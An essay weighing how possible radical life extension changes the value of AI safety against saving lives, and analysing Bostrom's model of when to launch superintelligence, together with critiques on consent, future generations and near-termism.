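A child saved from malaria may still die in an AI catastrophe. A 10% risk of one soon after the rescue lowers the child's expected remaining life from 203 years to 183, and a 50% risk lowers it to about 100. This makes bed nets less valuable compared with AI safety. But the risk reduces the child's ordinary 70 years by the same proportion, so the factor of 1.5 doesn't change.

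GiveWell recommends charities by cost-effectiveness. In an October 2022 discussion of *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, the forum user MichaelStJules argued that GiveWell should discount life-saving charities for the chance of extinction or a global catastrophe, rather than for the chance of transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world very drastically. If TAI arrives safely, the people saved may live longer and better lives, which makes saving them more valuable.

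To be consistent, we must use the same forecast of medicine for everyone, but under that forecast some people can have a better chance of a long life than others. A child in a poor country may have less access to a treatment for ageing, but is more likely than most adults to live until it exists. The table below shows how much such differences matter. It uses the life table's average of 44.8 ordinary years, which lowers the factor from 1.5 to 1.4.

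In the first four rows the catastrophe would happen now, and in every row medicine has a 10% chance of ending ageing.

| Assumption | Average person's expected years | Rescued child's expected years | AI safety's advantage is multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the same chance now | 45 → 180 | 70 → 203 | 1.4 |
| The rescued child has half the usual chance | 45 → 180 | 70 → 137 | 2.1 |
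| The treatment works only for children under 15 | 45 → 77 | 70 → 203 | 0.6 |
| The treatment arrives in 50 years | 45 → 104 | 70 → 194 | 0.8 |
| The catastrophe or the treatment would come in 20 years | 27 → 139 | 70 → 202 | 1.8 |

(The last two rows assume that 90% of rescued children live another 50 years and 98% live another 20.)

In two of these cases, the long lifespan makes saving children look better relative to AI safety. If the treatment takes 50 years to arrive, fewer than half of the people alive today will live to receive it, but most of the rescued children will. In the last row, the long lifespan makes saving children look worse, because people alive today will have lived many of their ordinary years by the time of the catastrophe, so the extra centuries are a larger share of what they would lose.

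### Keeping people alive until a treatment exists

The possibility of radical life extension also makes it more valuable to keep old people alive for a few more years. If someone would otherwise die at the start of a year, living through it is worth

1 + chance that the treatment arrives that year × extended lifespan

Suppose the 10% chance is spread evenly over the next 50 years, or 0.2% a year. An extra year is then worth 3.8 expected years (1 + 0.002 × 1,400). If the whole 10% falls within the next decade, each extra year in that decade is worth 15. A heart drug that gives an 80-year-old three more years would be worth 45 expected years instead of three, and one more month for a dying patient would be worth 15 months. These figures assume that the life-extension treatment works at any age and reaches the patient at once, which is a lot to expect for someone already dying.

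In *Fighting Aging as an Effective Altruism Cause* (2018), Turchin, Milova and colleagues applied this idea to metformin, a cheap diabetes drug that may slow ageing. In their model, medicine ends ageing in 2100, when the world has 10 billion people. If metformin adds three years to life expectancy, 250 million more people live until then. A trial to prove that the drug works would cost $60 million, or 24 cents for each additional survivor. Turchin and colleagues describe this as 10,000 times cheaper than saving a life with bed nets.

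The 24 cents pays only for the trial. If the drug cost $10 a year and 10 billion people took it for 30 years, the bill would be $3 trillion, or $12,000 for each person who lived to see ageing end, though the drug would have other benefits too. The comparison also breaks the consistency rule if it assumes that a child saved from malaria has no chance of living until 2100. Most people alive in 2100 will have been born after today, so on the narrow view most of the 250 million don't count. The argument would be much stronger for people alive now if a treatment arrived in the 2040s.

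### Income, education and pain relief

Counting the extra centuries usually makes saving lives more valuable relative to improving them. Suppose that for the price of saving one child, a charity could relieve enough chronic pain to add 70 quality-adjusted life-years. With ordinary lifespans, the two are equally good. If people have a 10% chance of living 1,400 years, saving the child is worth 203 years, while the pain relief is still worth about 70, because medicine that could end ageing could probably also cure the pain. The value of AI safety rises even more relative to pain relief, by the full factor of 4.4. Benefits that last a person's whole life are an exception. If nobody ever learned to restore sight, preventing a child from going blind would rise in value by about the same factor as saving the child's life.

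Money and schooling may even lose value, since people who share in the wealth from advanced AI will need a higher salary less. Cleo Nardo illustrates this with a choice between saving a five-year-old in Zambia from malaria and giving a year's salary to each of five Kenyan families, which include ten adults in total. Nardo measures how well a life goes by the logarithm of its total welfare, so every doubling counts equally. In this example, people live to 80 and have one unit of welfare a year without superintelligence. If superintelligence arrives, it arrives in 50 years, and people then live to 1,000 and each year is 1,000 times as good.

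| | Benefit of saving the child | Benefit of the cash |
|---|---|---|
| No superintelligence | 2.77 | 6.93 |
| Superintelligence in 50 years | 12.15 | 0.0005 |

The two options are equally good if the chance of superintelligence is about 26%. At 10%, the cash is still better. Nardo calls the numbers "completely made up", and they favour the cash, because in them one year's salary doubles each adult's welfare for life. The logarithm also favours the cash when the chance of superintelligence is low. If we simply added up welfare, the child would gain 950,045 units in a world with superintelligence, and even a 0.1% chance of superintelligence would make saving the child better.

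The extra centuries can also matter when a government compares the cost of saving a life with a fixed sum of money. If the sum is $10 million per death prevented, longer lifespans don't affect the result. Shulman and Thornley base their case for preventing catastrophes on standard cost-benefit analysis, so it doesn't need a forecast about ageing. If the sum is $250,000 per life-year, an average person's 176 expected years are worth $44 million, and AI safety is worth funding at up to 4.4 times the cost per life saved. But many road safety measures would then be worth funding at much higher costs too, because the people they save could also live for centuries. A government that used $44 million for deaths from AI and $10 million for deaths on the road would be counting that chance of a longer life only for the first group.

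### Whether preventing extinction is a special case

People who count future generations often argue that preventing extinction should come before other ways of saving lives, because humanity could recover from any smaller disaster. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, accept that future people count equally but question whether the population would recover. They compare risks by a long-term value ratio:

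long-term value ratio = share of all present and future lives lost ÷ share of present lives lost

Suppose that governments care only about present lives and have already divided their spending so that the last dollar spent on each risk protects the same number of them. A donor who also cares about future lives should then choose the risk with the highest ratio of the share of future lives lost to the share of present lives lost. Extinction has a ratio of 1, because it takes all present and all future lives. If a disaster kills 10% of people and the population later recovers, less than 10% of future lives are lost, so the ratio is below 1.

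Whether the population recovers depends on how many children the survivors have. If scarce land and other natural resources limit the population, survivors have more resources each, so they have larger families until the population recovers. If social norms determine family size, survivors have as many children as they otherwise would have, the population stays 10% smaller, and the ratio is 1. Survivors might also have fewer children, because a shortage of workers raises wages and parents lose more income when they take time away from work. In the standard economic model of family size that Alexandrie and Eden use, this makes the long-run loss proportionally larger than the initial loss if a disaster kills more than about 13% of people. In a later summary, Alexandrie adds that none of the models predicts a recovery if a disaster such as an asteroid destroys people, capital and natural resources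 in equal proportion.

A child saved from malaria may also have descendants. To keep the population permanently larger in the economic model, each person saved needs a matching share of the world's capital. Alexandrie and Eden therefore add $40,000 of capital to the $5,000 for bed nets, for a total of $45,000 per life. At that rate, $100 saves about 0.0022 of a life in a population of 8 billion. If the population stays larger by the same proportion forever and 10<sup>24</sup> people are still to come, the $100 adds about 275 billion future lives. That is more than 1,000 times an earlier estimate for $100 spent on preventing engineered pandemics. Alexandrie and Eden warn against taking the figure literally, since it requires their model of family size to hold for the rest of human history.

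All these results depend on future births. If we count only people alive today, the numerator and denominator of the ratio measure the same loss, so the ratio is 1 for every risk and preventing extinction has no special status. It also doesn't matter whether the population recovers. If natural resources limit the population, saving a child may mean that someone else is never born, so there might be no lasting gain if we count all present and future lives. If we count only people alive today, the child's 203 expected years still count in full.

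## The case for building AI sooner to save the living

Extended lifespans are a reason to build AI sooner as well as to make it safer, because people die while they wait for it. Bostrom puts the world's deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. If safe AI would have given each of those people another 1,400 years, a year's delay loses 87 billion life-years. That is about three quarters of the 115 billion expected life-years lost to a 1% risk of catastrophe. So a year's delay is worthwhile for people alive today if it lowers the risk by more than roughly three quarters of a percentage point. If AI would not lengthen anyone's life, waiting would lose no life-years.

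### The launch-or-never threshold

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. If the launch goes wrong, everyone dies at once. If it succeeds, people live another 1,400 years on average. If nobody ever launches it, they live another 40. With a risk of x, launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400 ≈ 97%

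At a 90% risk, for example, people who launch can expect 140 more years on average, still more than 40. The table shows how the threshold changes with what a successful launch would achieve.

| Result of a successful launch | Average years left | Launching raises life expectancy if the risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of 1,400 years, otherwise 40 | 53.6 | 25% |
| 20 extra years for everyone | 60 | 33% |
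| Everyone lives to about 150, as Amodei predicts | 115 | 65% |
| 10% chance of 1,400 years, otherwise 40 | 176 | 77% |
| 1,400 years for everyone | 1,400 | 97% |

If life after the launch is also twice as good, each of those years counts double. The threshold then rises from 33% to 67% for a gain of 20 years, but only from 97.1% to 98.6% for 1,400 years.

In the forum version, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers. When a reader took 97% to be an acceptable risk, he replied that this description could be highly misleading. The calculation shows only that, on its assumptions, launching raises life expectancy at any risk up to that level. It leaves out how the gains are shared, whether later years are worth as much as earlier ones, and the option of waiting. At a 50% risk, launching now gives people an average of 700 years, which is far better than the 40 they would have without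 a launch but may be much worse than launching in ten years.

### Waiting while the risk falls

In Bostrom's timing model, people can delay AI while researchers make it safer. During each year of delay, 2.5% of people die, and the risk from AI falls by a fixed percentage of its current level.

Suppose research cuts the risk by 10% a year. If the risk is now 50%, another year of research lowers it to 45%, and five percentage points of 1,400 years are worth 70 years per person. The 2.5% who die in the meantime each miss a 50% chance of 1,400 years, an average loss of 17.5 years per person, so it pays to wait. If the risk is only 10%, another year lowers it to 9%. That is worth 14 years, while the deaths cost 31.5, so it is better to launch. The gains and losses balance at

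highest acceptable risk = (d − m) ÷ (d + r)

where d is the death rate during the wait, m is the death rate after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which the risk falls (0.105 for a fall of 10% a year). In this example the result is 19%, so people who start with a 50% risk should wait 9.4 years for it to fall that far. About 21% of them die during the wait and the rest then face the 19% risk, which means that 64% get to live the longer lives. If they had launched immediately, 50% would have.

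The table gives some of the best delays in Bostrom's model, without discounting.

| Yearly fall in the risk | 5% risk now | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | none | none | none | none | 58 years |
| 1% | none | none | none | 14 years | 36 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

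If research makes quick progress, people don't need to wait long. If it makes very slow progress, waiting achieves too little to make up for the deaths. At a fall of 1% a year, the model recommends launching at any risk below 69%. Long delays are best only when the danger is high and progress is slow but not negligible. (A 3% discount rate lengthens many of the delays. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, the best delay goes from none to 29 years.)

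A lower starting risk brings the launch forward but often doesn't make it safer. If risk falls by a tenth each year, cutting today's risk from 50% to 40% would shorten the wait from 9.4 years to 7.3, and people would still launch at a 19% risk. Similarly, Binder (2021) worries in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk, because people who mainly value their own survival should accept bigger gambles than would be rational for humanity as a whole. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.)

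The model favors building AI soon in large part because it assumes that 2.5% of people die each year. The actual figure is about 0.75% of the world's population, or 62 million people. The rate for people alive today will rise as they age, but most of their deaths are decades away, and the model applies the 2.5% rate from the start. With a death rate of 0.75%, the highest acceptable risk in the example falls from 19% to 6%. If we use the 2026 life table instead of a constant rate, the best delay grows from eight months to about nine years when the initial risk is 20%, and from 9.4 years to about 16 when it is 50%. Waiting therefore loses considerably fewer life-years over the first decade or two than the table above implies.

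### A short pause once AI is ready

Nobody can launch superintelligence yet, so Bostrom also divides the wait into the time until AI is capable enough and a deliberate pause before anyone deploys it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest early in the pause, when researchers can test the real system and use it to help with their work. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years of the pause, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for the five years after that, and then 2% a year. The risk therefore falls by nearly half in the first 1.3 years and, at the 5% rate, by less than a quarter of what is left over the next five years.

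In the table's scenario, AI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. The scenario also assumes a 3% discount rate, that life after launch is twice as good as it is now, and that each extra year is worth somewhat less than the one before.

| Risk if AI were launched today | Best pause once AI is ready | Best launch date if developers can also speed up |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 5 years before AI would have been ready |
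| 5% | 3.6 months | 4.7 years before |
| 20% | 9.4 months | 3.7 years before |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 3.7 years before |
| 80% | 2.2 years | 2.2 years after |
| 99% | 5.7 years | 5.7 years after |

If the risk started at 50%, it would fall to 39% by the time AI was ready and to 20% after the pause. If developers could skip the five years of development, their best course under the model would be to do so, then pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of 26%. Bostrom summarises this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

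In another version of the model, developers don't know how dangerous their system is but can run imperfect safety tests. In the scenario above, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In some other scenarios, the tests shorten the pause, because a system that keeps passing can be launched sooner. Bostrom notes that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

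It is unclear who could carry out such a pause. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading company using its lead to take extra precautions, since the pause would end automatically when a rival caught up. But he thinks current leads are a few months, so a company acting alone might not manage 1.3 years. A government ban or a treaty could last longer, but he fears it might push the work into military or secret projects, or never end. The people who decide are usually neither very old nor very ill, so they can delay a launch at little personal risk, and so can their successors.

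### If medicine lengthens life first

The argument for hurrying assumes that people would otherwise grow old and die on schedule. Suppose there is a chance c that ordinary medicine ends ageing in time for people alive today, even if nobody ever launches superintelligence. The launch-or-never threshold is then

97% × (1 − c)

It falls to 87% if the chance is 10%, and to 49% if the chance is 50%.

The effect on timing can be larger. People who had already stopped ageing would gain no extra years from a launch, so on life expectancy alone they should wait until the risk was practically zero. In Bostrom's model they would still launch eventually, because life afterwards is twice as good and they want to enjoy it sooner. The next table gives the best length of pause if AI is ready today.

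| Risk now | Ordinary death rate, 3% discount rate | Medicine has ended ageing, 3% | Medicine has ended ageing, 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 4.9 months | 1.3 years |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 5.1 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 18.0 years | 33.8 years |

People could start waiting longer once they were confident that a treatment was coming. But death rates could also rise. Bostrom thinks a rise is more likely than a fall just before superintelligence, because AI systems at that stage might help people make biological weapons or provoke a major war. If the death rate doubled to 5% a year, the best pause at a risk of 80% would shrink from 6.3 years to 2.6.

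Some readers objected that the paper models safety progress in detail but never estimates the chance that medicine will end ageing without superintelligence. In the discussion, Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, as would progress in freezing people after death, if future doctors could revive them. But he pointed out that research on ageing has been slow so far and that hardly anyone signs up to be frozen. He gave no probabilities.

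The demographic evidence supports his view of current medicine, which has little prospect of ending ageing within a few decades. It is less relevant to medicine aided by AI systems short of superintelligence. If those systems could help biologists slow ageing, people might gain many of the extra years without the larger risk of building superintelligence. The case for hurrying therefore depends on whether ending ageing requires superintelligence or only much better research tools.

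### How much risk a richer, longer life is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper 2023, final version 2024), Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept if AI would also make them much richer. In the model, consumption grows by 2% a year without AI, and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year, but there is a one-time risk at the start that everyone dies. The highest acceptable risk depends on risk aversion, meaning how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer.

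| Risk aversion | AI leaves the death rate at 1% | AI halves the death rate to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Jones considers values of 2 or more to be more plausible. At those values, money can improve a year of life only up to a limit, which doesn't apply to adding years. Even infinite consumption would therefore raise the acceptable risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%, or from 1.9% to 2.6%.

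A simple calculation shows where most of the increase comes from. Jones's planner, who decides for society as a whole, discounts the future by 2% a year: 1% for the death rate and another 1% on top of it. Halving the death rate reduces the total to 1.5%, which makes the future worth a third more. The planner could then accept a 25% risk of losing that future and be no worse off (1 − 1.5 ÷ 2). If AI lowered the death rate to 0.07%, as Bostrom assumes, the same calculation would give 46%. Much of the gap between 46% and Bostrom's 97% comes from the extra 1% discount.

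However, Jones's planner also counts people who are born later. The 1% is the planner's discount rate minus the birth rate, which is subtracted because each new generation adds to the total. If the birth rate is 1.6% a year, about the world's current rate, the full discount rate is 2.6%. Someone who discounted at that rate and counted only people alive today would accept a risk of about 14%, rather than 25%, in return for halving the death rate. So the figures of 29% and 26.5% are not estimates of the risk that people alive today should accept for their own sake.

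Counting future people can make a planner more willing to risk extinction, because later generations would also live longer if AI lowered the death rate. In a version of the model with infinite consumption and much less discounting, Jones finds that the acceptable risk falls to 3.1% or 0.9% if AI doesn't lengthen lives, but rises above 90% if it halves the death rate. The higher figure depends on the choice being between AI now and AI never. If people could wait until AI was safer, later generations would still get longer lives, with less danger of never being born. Jones acknowledges that the model leaves out safety research and the option to delay.

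### Consent and what people want

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, rather than to Russian roulette. But nobody could opt out of a launch the way a patient can refuse surgery. Häggström complains that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree to a launch, but he doesn't insist on unanimity, since that would amount to a ban.

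Bostrom answered a similar objection in the forum discussion. He said that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform the decision no matter who should make it, just as it can inform a patient. He also expects the real decision to come from processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate. This is a good defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't give a company the right to act on the result without asking anyone.

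Häggström also doubts that people have the preferences the model assumes. He thinks the average person, asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would find the question absurd rather than name 95%, 20% or even 1%. He considers it paternalistic to reply that people are confused about their own interests, and he rejects such paternalism when it means accepting a 95% chance that everyone dies.

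Surveys partly support him, since most people give an ideal lifespan of around 90. Suppose a 34-year-old with 40 years left wants to live to 90 and no longer. A successful launch would add 16 years that this person wants. By the logic of Bostrom's threshold, they should refuse any risk above 29%.

Many people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. They also want their children to be happy and the world to continue. Bostrom thinks that concern for family roughly cancels out, because a grandmother may want to delay AI for her grandchildren's sake while they want to hurry it for hers. He accepts that a wish for the world not to end would need a separate analysis, which he has not done.

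### Unequal gains for old and young

If the only choice is to launch now or never, the highest acceptable risk is similar for people of all ages. An 80-year-old with eight and a half years left gains life expectancy at any risk below 99.4%, and a newborn at any risk below 94.7%. Age matters much more when launch can be delayed. The 80-year-old has a 5.9% chance of dying within a year. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the timing formula puts the highest risk acceptable to that person at roughly 35%. Healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries already have the death rate that safe AI is assumed to give everyone. Waiting another year does not reduce their life expectancy, so they have no reason yet to accept a risk that research could remove.

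Bostrom recognises this conflict. He says people who are old, ill, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose or can't wait as long. He argues that the best launch date becomes earlier if society gives priority to the worse off. Poor countries have younger populations, but their people still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

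Bostrom uses an example to answer the objection that the young are worse off because they have had less life so far. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have the same genetic disease. Both will die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. Bostrom finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to the dose just for having lived fewer years.

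What Bostrom calls the "full cup" view implies a considerably later launch. On this view, life after about 70 adds little, so the old have little at stake and the young could lose decades that matter. He thinks it confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. Even ill people often value their remaining time highly. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

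The old may deserve extra weight for these reasons, but the young would still suffer most of the harm if AI were launched too early. Half the people alive today are in their early thirties or younger, so a launch date that is best on average may be too early for most of them.

### Outcomes worse than death

In Bostrom's model, launching AI leads either to long, good lives or to death. Some readers pointed out that AI could also keep people alive in misery, for instance by giving a few people permanent power over everyone else. If a launch has a 10% chance of producing lives as bad as 1,400 good years are good, the highest acceptable risk of death falls from 97% to 77%. If those lives were ten times as bad, launching would be worse than never launching, even with no risk of death.

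Bostrom treats the possibility that people survive a failed launch as a reason to accept more risk. His 97% refers to the chance of extinction. A misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with ours, might not kill everyone, so he suggests that the tolerable chance of building one could be even higher, plausibly as high as 100%. This holds only if the survivors would have lives worth living.

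### Leaving out future generations

Other critics objected to counting only existing people. One argued in the forum discussion that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have risked everything for a slim chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse counting only existing people, all things considered. He thinks the approach is worth examining separately because it may be one part of a more plausible view, like a group within a "moral parliament". He added that governments spend far more on the current population than on people in the distant future.

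The critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding whether humanity dies out, and this seems right. Governments that plan for centuries of nuclear waste storage give future people some weight. Häggström is harsher and calls the paper's disclaimer "a kind of deniability clause". He thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leave future generations for later work.

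In the model, even a little concern for future people justifies a later launch. In the example where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best launch date for people alive today is in 9.4 years, when the risk is 19%. Launching then gives them an average of 910 more years. If they were willing to give up a tenth of those years for the sake of future generations, they could wait almost 20 years, by which time the risk of extinction would be about 6%.

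Concern for future people also gives a reason to distinguish a 19% chance that everyone dies from the certain death of 19% of people. Each person alive today has a 19% chance of dying in both cases, but in the second, the surviving 81% can still have children. Bostrom's model treats the two as equal, since he notes that his risk figure can stand for the expected share of the population that dies. Jones makes the same assumption, but admits that many people would disagree and might want a lower cap on the risk of extinction.

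## Whether extended lifespans bring speculative future value back in

Much of the case for building AI sooner depends on years that nobody has ever lived and that mostly lie more than a century away. The larger estimates of what people would lose in a catastrophe depend on the same years. But some people turned to near-termist arguments to keep guesses about the distant future out of decisions about AI. They can object as follows:

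1. A near-termist case for reducing AI risk should not depend on speculative value far in the future.
2. The extra years of extended lives are speculative, and nearly all of them are far in the future.
3. So a case that needs those years is not near-termist.

The argument is valid, and the second premise is hard to dispute. The first is less clear, because people mean different things by "near-termist".

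### Three meanings of "near-termist"

Some people call an argument near-termist if it counts only people who already exist. An estimate based on extended lifespans qualifies, since people alive today would live all 1,400 years. Someone who rejects longtermism because nobody is worse off for never being born can't exclude the extra centuries for that reason.

Others mean an argument that counts only the next century or so. *Prudential Longtermism* borrows its 100-year boundary from Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill's *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). Fewer than 97 of the 1,400 years fall before that boundary. If we drop the rest, the mixed baseline, which assumes a 10% chance of an extended life, shrinks from 176 years to about 46, only six more than with an ordinary lifespan.

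But 1,400 years is short by longtermist standards. Greaves and MacAskill mention that the Earth could remain habitable for another billion years, about 700,000 times as long. Someone can reasonably refuse to plan for a billion years and still care about the next thousand, but they need a different boundary and a reason for it.

In a third sense, a near-termist argument is one that relies only on well-supported forecasts, however distant their dates. Centuries of death records support the forecast that most of today's five-year-olds will be alive in 2080. The forecast that AI will cure Alzheimer's by 2032 has much less support, even though the date is nearer. The extended count falls far short of this standard, because nobody has yet stopped a person from ageing.

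| Meaning of "near-termist" | Ordinary life-years | Extended life-years |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only existing people | Meets it | Meets it |
| Counts only the next century | Meets it almost entirely | Fails |
| Relies only on well-supported forecasts | Lifespans meet it, but the risk from AI does not | Fails |

Ordinary life-years do not fully meet the third standard either. We can estimate how many years people have left from life tables, but we have no comparable record for estimating whether the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% or 10%. Applying the standard strictly would rule out any estimate of AI risk, so the objection to extended lifespans must be that they add a second weak forecast to the forecast of catastrophe.

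Which meaning matters to a person depends on why they reject longtermism. Wilkinson (2023), in *How to neglect the long term*, discusses critics who reject it on normative grounds, without looking closely at the facts about the future. Those who do so because they think possible people don't count can still accept counting extended lifespans. People who reject longtermism because they doubt anyone can predict the distant future should be suspicious of extended lifespans for the same reason.

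Counting only existing people does little to exclude speculative future value. In *Person-affecting views may be dominated*, Shulman points out that existing people might include aliens. If some live in distant galaxies and have very long lifespans, a civilisation descended from ours could reach them and help or harm them. A person-affecting view would then give great weight to how our civilisation develops over billions of years, even though our descendants would matter only as a means of helping the aliens.

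### Prudential longtermism

Gustafsson and Kosonen would accept much of the charge, because they set out to show that person-affecting views can lead to longtermism. Their prudential longtermism has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, most of the difference our acts can make to how well a person's life goes comes from their effects in the far future. In the strong form, those effects are so much larger that we can often ignore the rest.

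The weak form is where their 8% threshold comes from. If medicine ends ageing for a person with 50 ordinary years left, 94 of the 770 years they can then expect fall within the next century and 676 after it. Let q be the chance that it does. The later years outnumber the earlier ones if

676q > 94q + 50(1 − q)

The left side is the expected number of years the person lives after the next century. The right side is the expected number during the century, which is the sum of 94 years with the treatment and 50 without it, each weighted by its probability. The inequality holds if q is above 7.9%. At 8%, the person can expect about 54 years during the century and about 54 after it.

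If we also include Ord's one-in-six risk of extinction per century and assume it never falls, life expectancy without ageing drops to about 320 years, and the threshold rises to about 25%. The weak form therefore holds only if there is a fairly good chance of ending ageing or the world becomes much safer.

The strong form is far harder to reach, because Gustafsson and Kosonen require at least 10,000 times as many expected years after the next century as during it, or an expected lifespan of about a million years. Even if a treatment for ageing were certain to work, the ratio would be only about seven with their death rate and 14 with Bostrom's. A ratio of 10,000 would require a yearly risk of dying of no more than one in a million. Freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them doesn't solve the problem, since an accident could still destroy a revived person's brain.

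So the strong form depends on uploading, scanning a person's brain and running a simulation of it on a computer. A simulation with backups could survive accidents that would kill a body. But if it forgot even a little of its past each year, later years would matter less and less to the person scanned. Gustafsson and Kosonen therefore put more weight on the possibility of running many copies.

One argument starts with a single copy of a person that lives four good years. Adding a second copy that lives one good year seems no worse for the original person. Replacing these two lives with two lives of three good years each raises the total from five years to six, so the two three-year copies are better for the person than the single four-year copy. If this is right, the value of a person's future grows with the number of copies, and a computer might run an enormous number of them.

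Counting simulated copies of people alive today brings the speculative value back in full. A future with trillions of these copies requires much the same technology as the vast populations that longtermists imagine, and its value is about as hard to estimate. The argument also works only if the simulations are conscious and each copy counts as a continuation of the person. Shulman notes that some philosophers think a person who splits in two ceases to exist. On that view, copying adds nothing for people alive today.

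The 1,400-year figure doesn't require any of this. Bostrom mentions uploads with backup copies as a reason to think the figure is conservative, but says his argument doesn't depend on them.

### Waiting to see whether ageing ends

In November 2025, Bouchard published a reply on the EA Forum whose title describes prudential longtermism as "defanged by the strategy of procrastination". People will find out within an ordinary lifetime whether medicine can keep them alive for centuries, so they lose little by waiting until then to prepare for the year 2900. If they arrange their lives around those extra centuries now and never get them, they will have wasted part of their lives.

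Waiting to find out whether ageing can be stopped makes sense for savings, careers and most other plans, because people can change them later. It doesn't work for risks that might kill people before they find out. Suppose there is a 10% risk of an AI catastrophe, all of it within the next ten years, and that it will take 20 years to learn whether ageing can be stopped. People who wait for the answer before deciding how much to spend on safety will either have died or have no danger left to prevent. So people have to decide now, using their current estimate of the chance of an extended life.

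Bouchard allows this exception both for individuals who might die and for humanity as a whole. Longtermism has a similar exception. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney, 2023) describes the standard case for longtermism as resting on a small set of risks to the far future and a small set of choices about them. Waiting would make more sense if the danger were 50 years away and the answer 20 years away, provided that safety researchers could still do the necessary work in the remaining 30 years.

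An individual also can't postpone staying alive. *An analogy between longtermism and lifespan extension* considers a health regimen that costs $12,000 a year and lengthens life by 20%. Spending the same money on other things would make life 30% better. For someone with 40 years left, the regimen gives 48 years and the better life is worth 52, so the regimen looks worse. But the eight extra years also give the person more time in which a treatment for ageing might arrive. If they raise the chance of receiving it by just 0.3 percentage points, that makes up the four-year difference (0.003 × 1,360 is about four years).

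Bouchard also raises an objection about credit. A month's food keeps a person alive for a month, or for decades if we assume they will go on eating. Similarly, preventing a catastrophe this year gives people 1,400 years only if nothing else kills them first. An estimate can account for this by including later dangers in life expectancy. But adding up the credit for several efforts can still mislead. If ten safety measures are all necessary for survival, each person would lose 1,400 years if any one of them were removed. Together, the ten measures still save each person 1,400 years, not 14,000.

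### Whether dangerous AI implies life-extending AI

The main defence of counting extended lifespans is that it adds little to the speculation already in the estimate. Anyone who thinks AI could kill everyone has accepted that it may become far more capable than people. AI that capable could presumably transform medicine too, so it would be inconsistent to take the danger seriously and dismiss much longer lives as science fiction.

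Even some opponents of rapid AI development accept that superintelligence could radically extend lives. Häggström, who finds Bostrom's conclusions abhorrent, writes that the prospects for this "do look excellent" if someone builds a superintelligence that shares our goals. *Nick Bostrom: Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a forum post about Bostrom's paper, separately assumes that superintelligence is possible and that a version aligned with our goals could quickly deliver biological immortality. The author believes both, but one can accept the first and doubt the second.

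Killing people is also easier than keeping them alive. An AI system needs only one working method to kill everyone, but to end ageing it would have to repair many different tissues without causing cancer or other damage, and doctors would have to get the treatment to billions of people. By the 1960s, physicists and engineers had built weapons that could destroy most large cities, but this did not bring a cure for cancer any closer.

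How well the defence works depends on the kind of catastrophe. Suppose a terrorist uses a fairly modest AI system to design a virus. Such a system might know a great deal about viruses and still be unable to slow ageing. If we put the chance of radical life extension at 5% in a world that avoids this attack, the baseline is 108 years. Now suppose the danger is a superintelligence that escapes human control. Such a system could out-think every biologist, so a 50% chance of radical life extension might be reasonable if people keep control of it, which gives a baseline of 720 years. An estimate that covers both dangers should not use 720 years for both.

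The defence does show that people who doubt that superintelligence will arrive often reduce the estimate twice, once through the risk of catastrophe and once through the baseline. Suppose someone sees only a 10% chance that superintelligence is built in the coming decades. If it is built, they see a 20% chance that it kills everyone and, if everyone isn't killed, a 50% chance that it ends ageing in time. The risk of catastrophe is then 2%. The overall chance of an extended life is 4% (10% × 80% × 50%), which gives a baseline of 94 years and an expected loss of 1.9 years per person.

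But this catastrophe can happen only if superintelligence arrives, and in that case the chance of an extended life without the catastrophe is 50%, not 4%. The right baseline is therefore 720 years, and the expected loss is 2% of that, or 14.4 years. The low chance of superintelligence has already reduced the risk to 2%, so it should not reduce the baseline as well.

A high risk of catastrophe doesn't justify the 50%, which still needs a separate argument. In the forum discussion of Bostrom's paper, a critic complained that the answer follows trivially if we assume that AI can provide immortality and nothing else can. Bostrom does repeat his simplest calculation for a launch that adds only 20 years. Someone who accepts the danger from superintelligence could think a gain of only 20 years is more likely, perhaps because ageing has too many causes to treat together.

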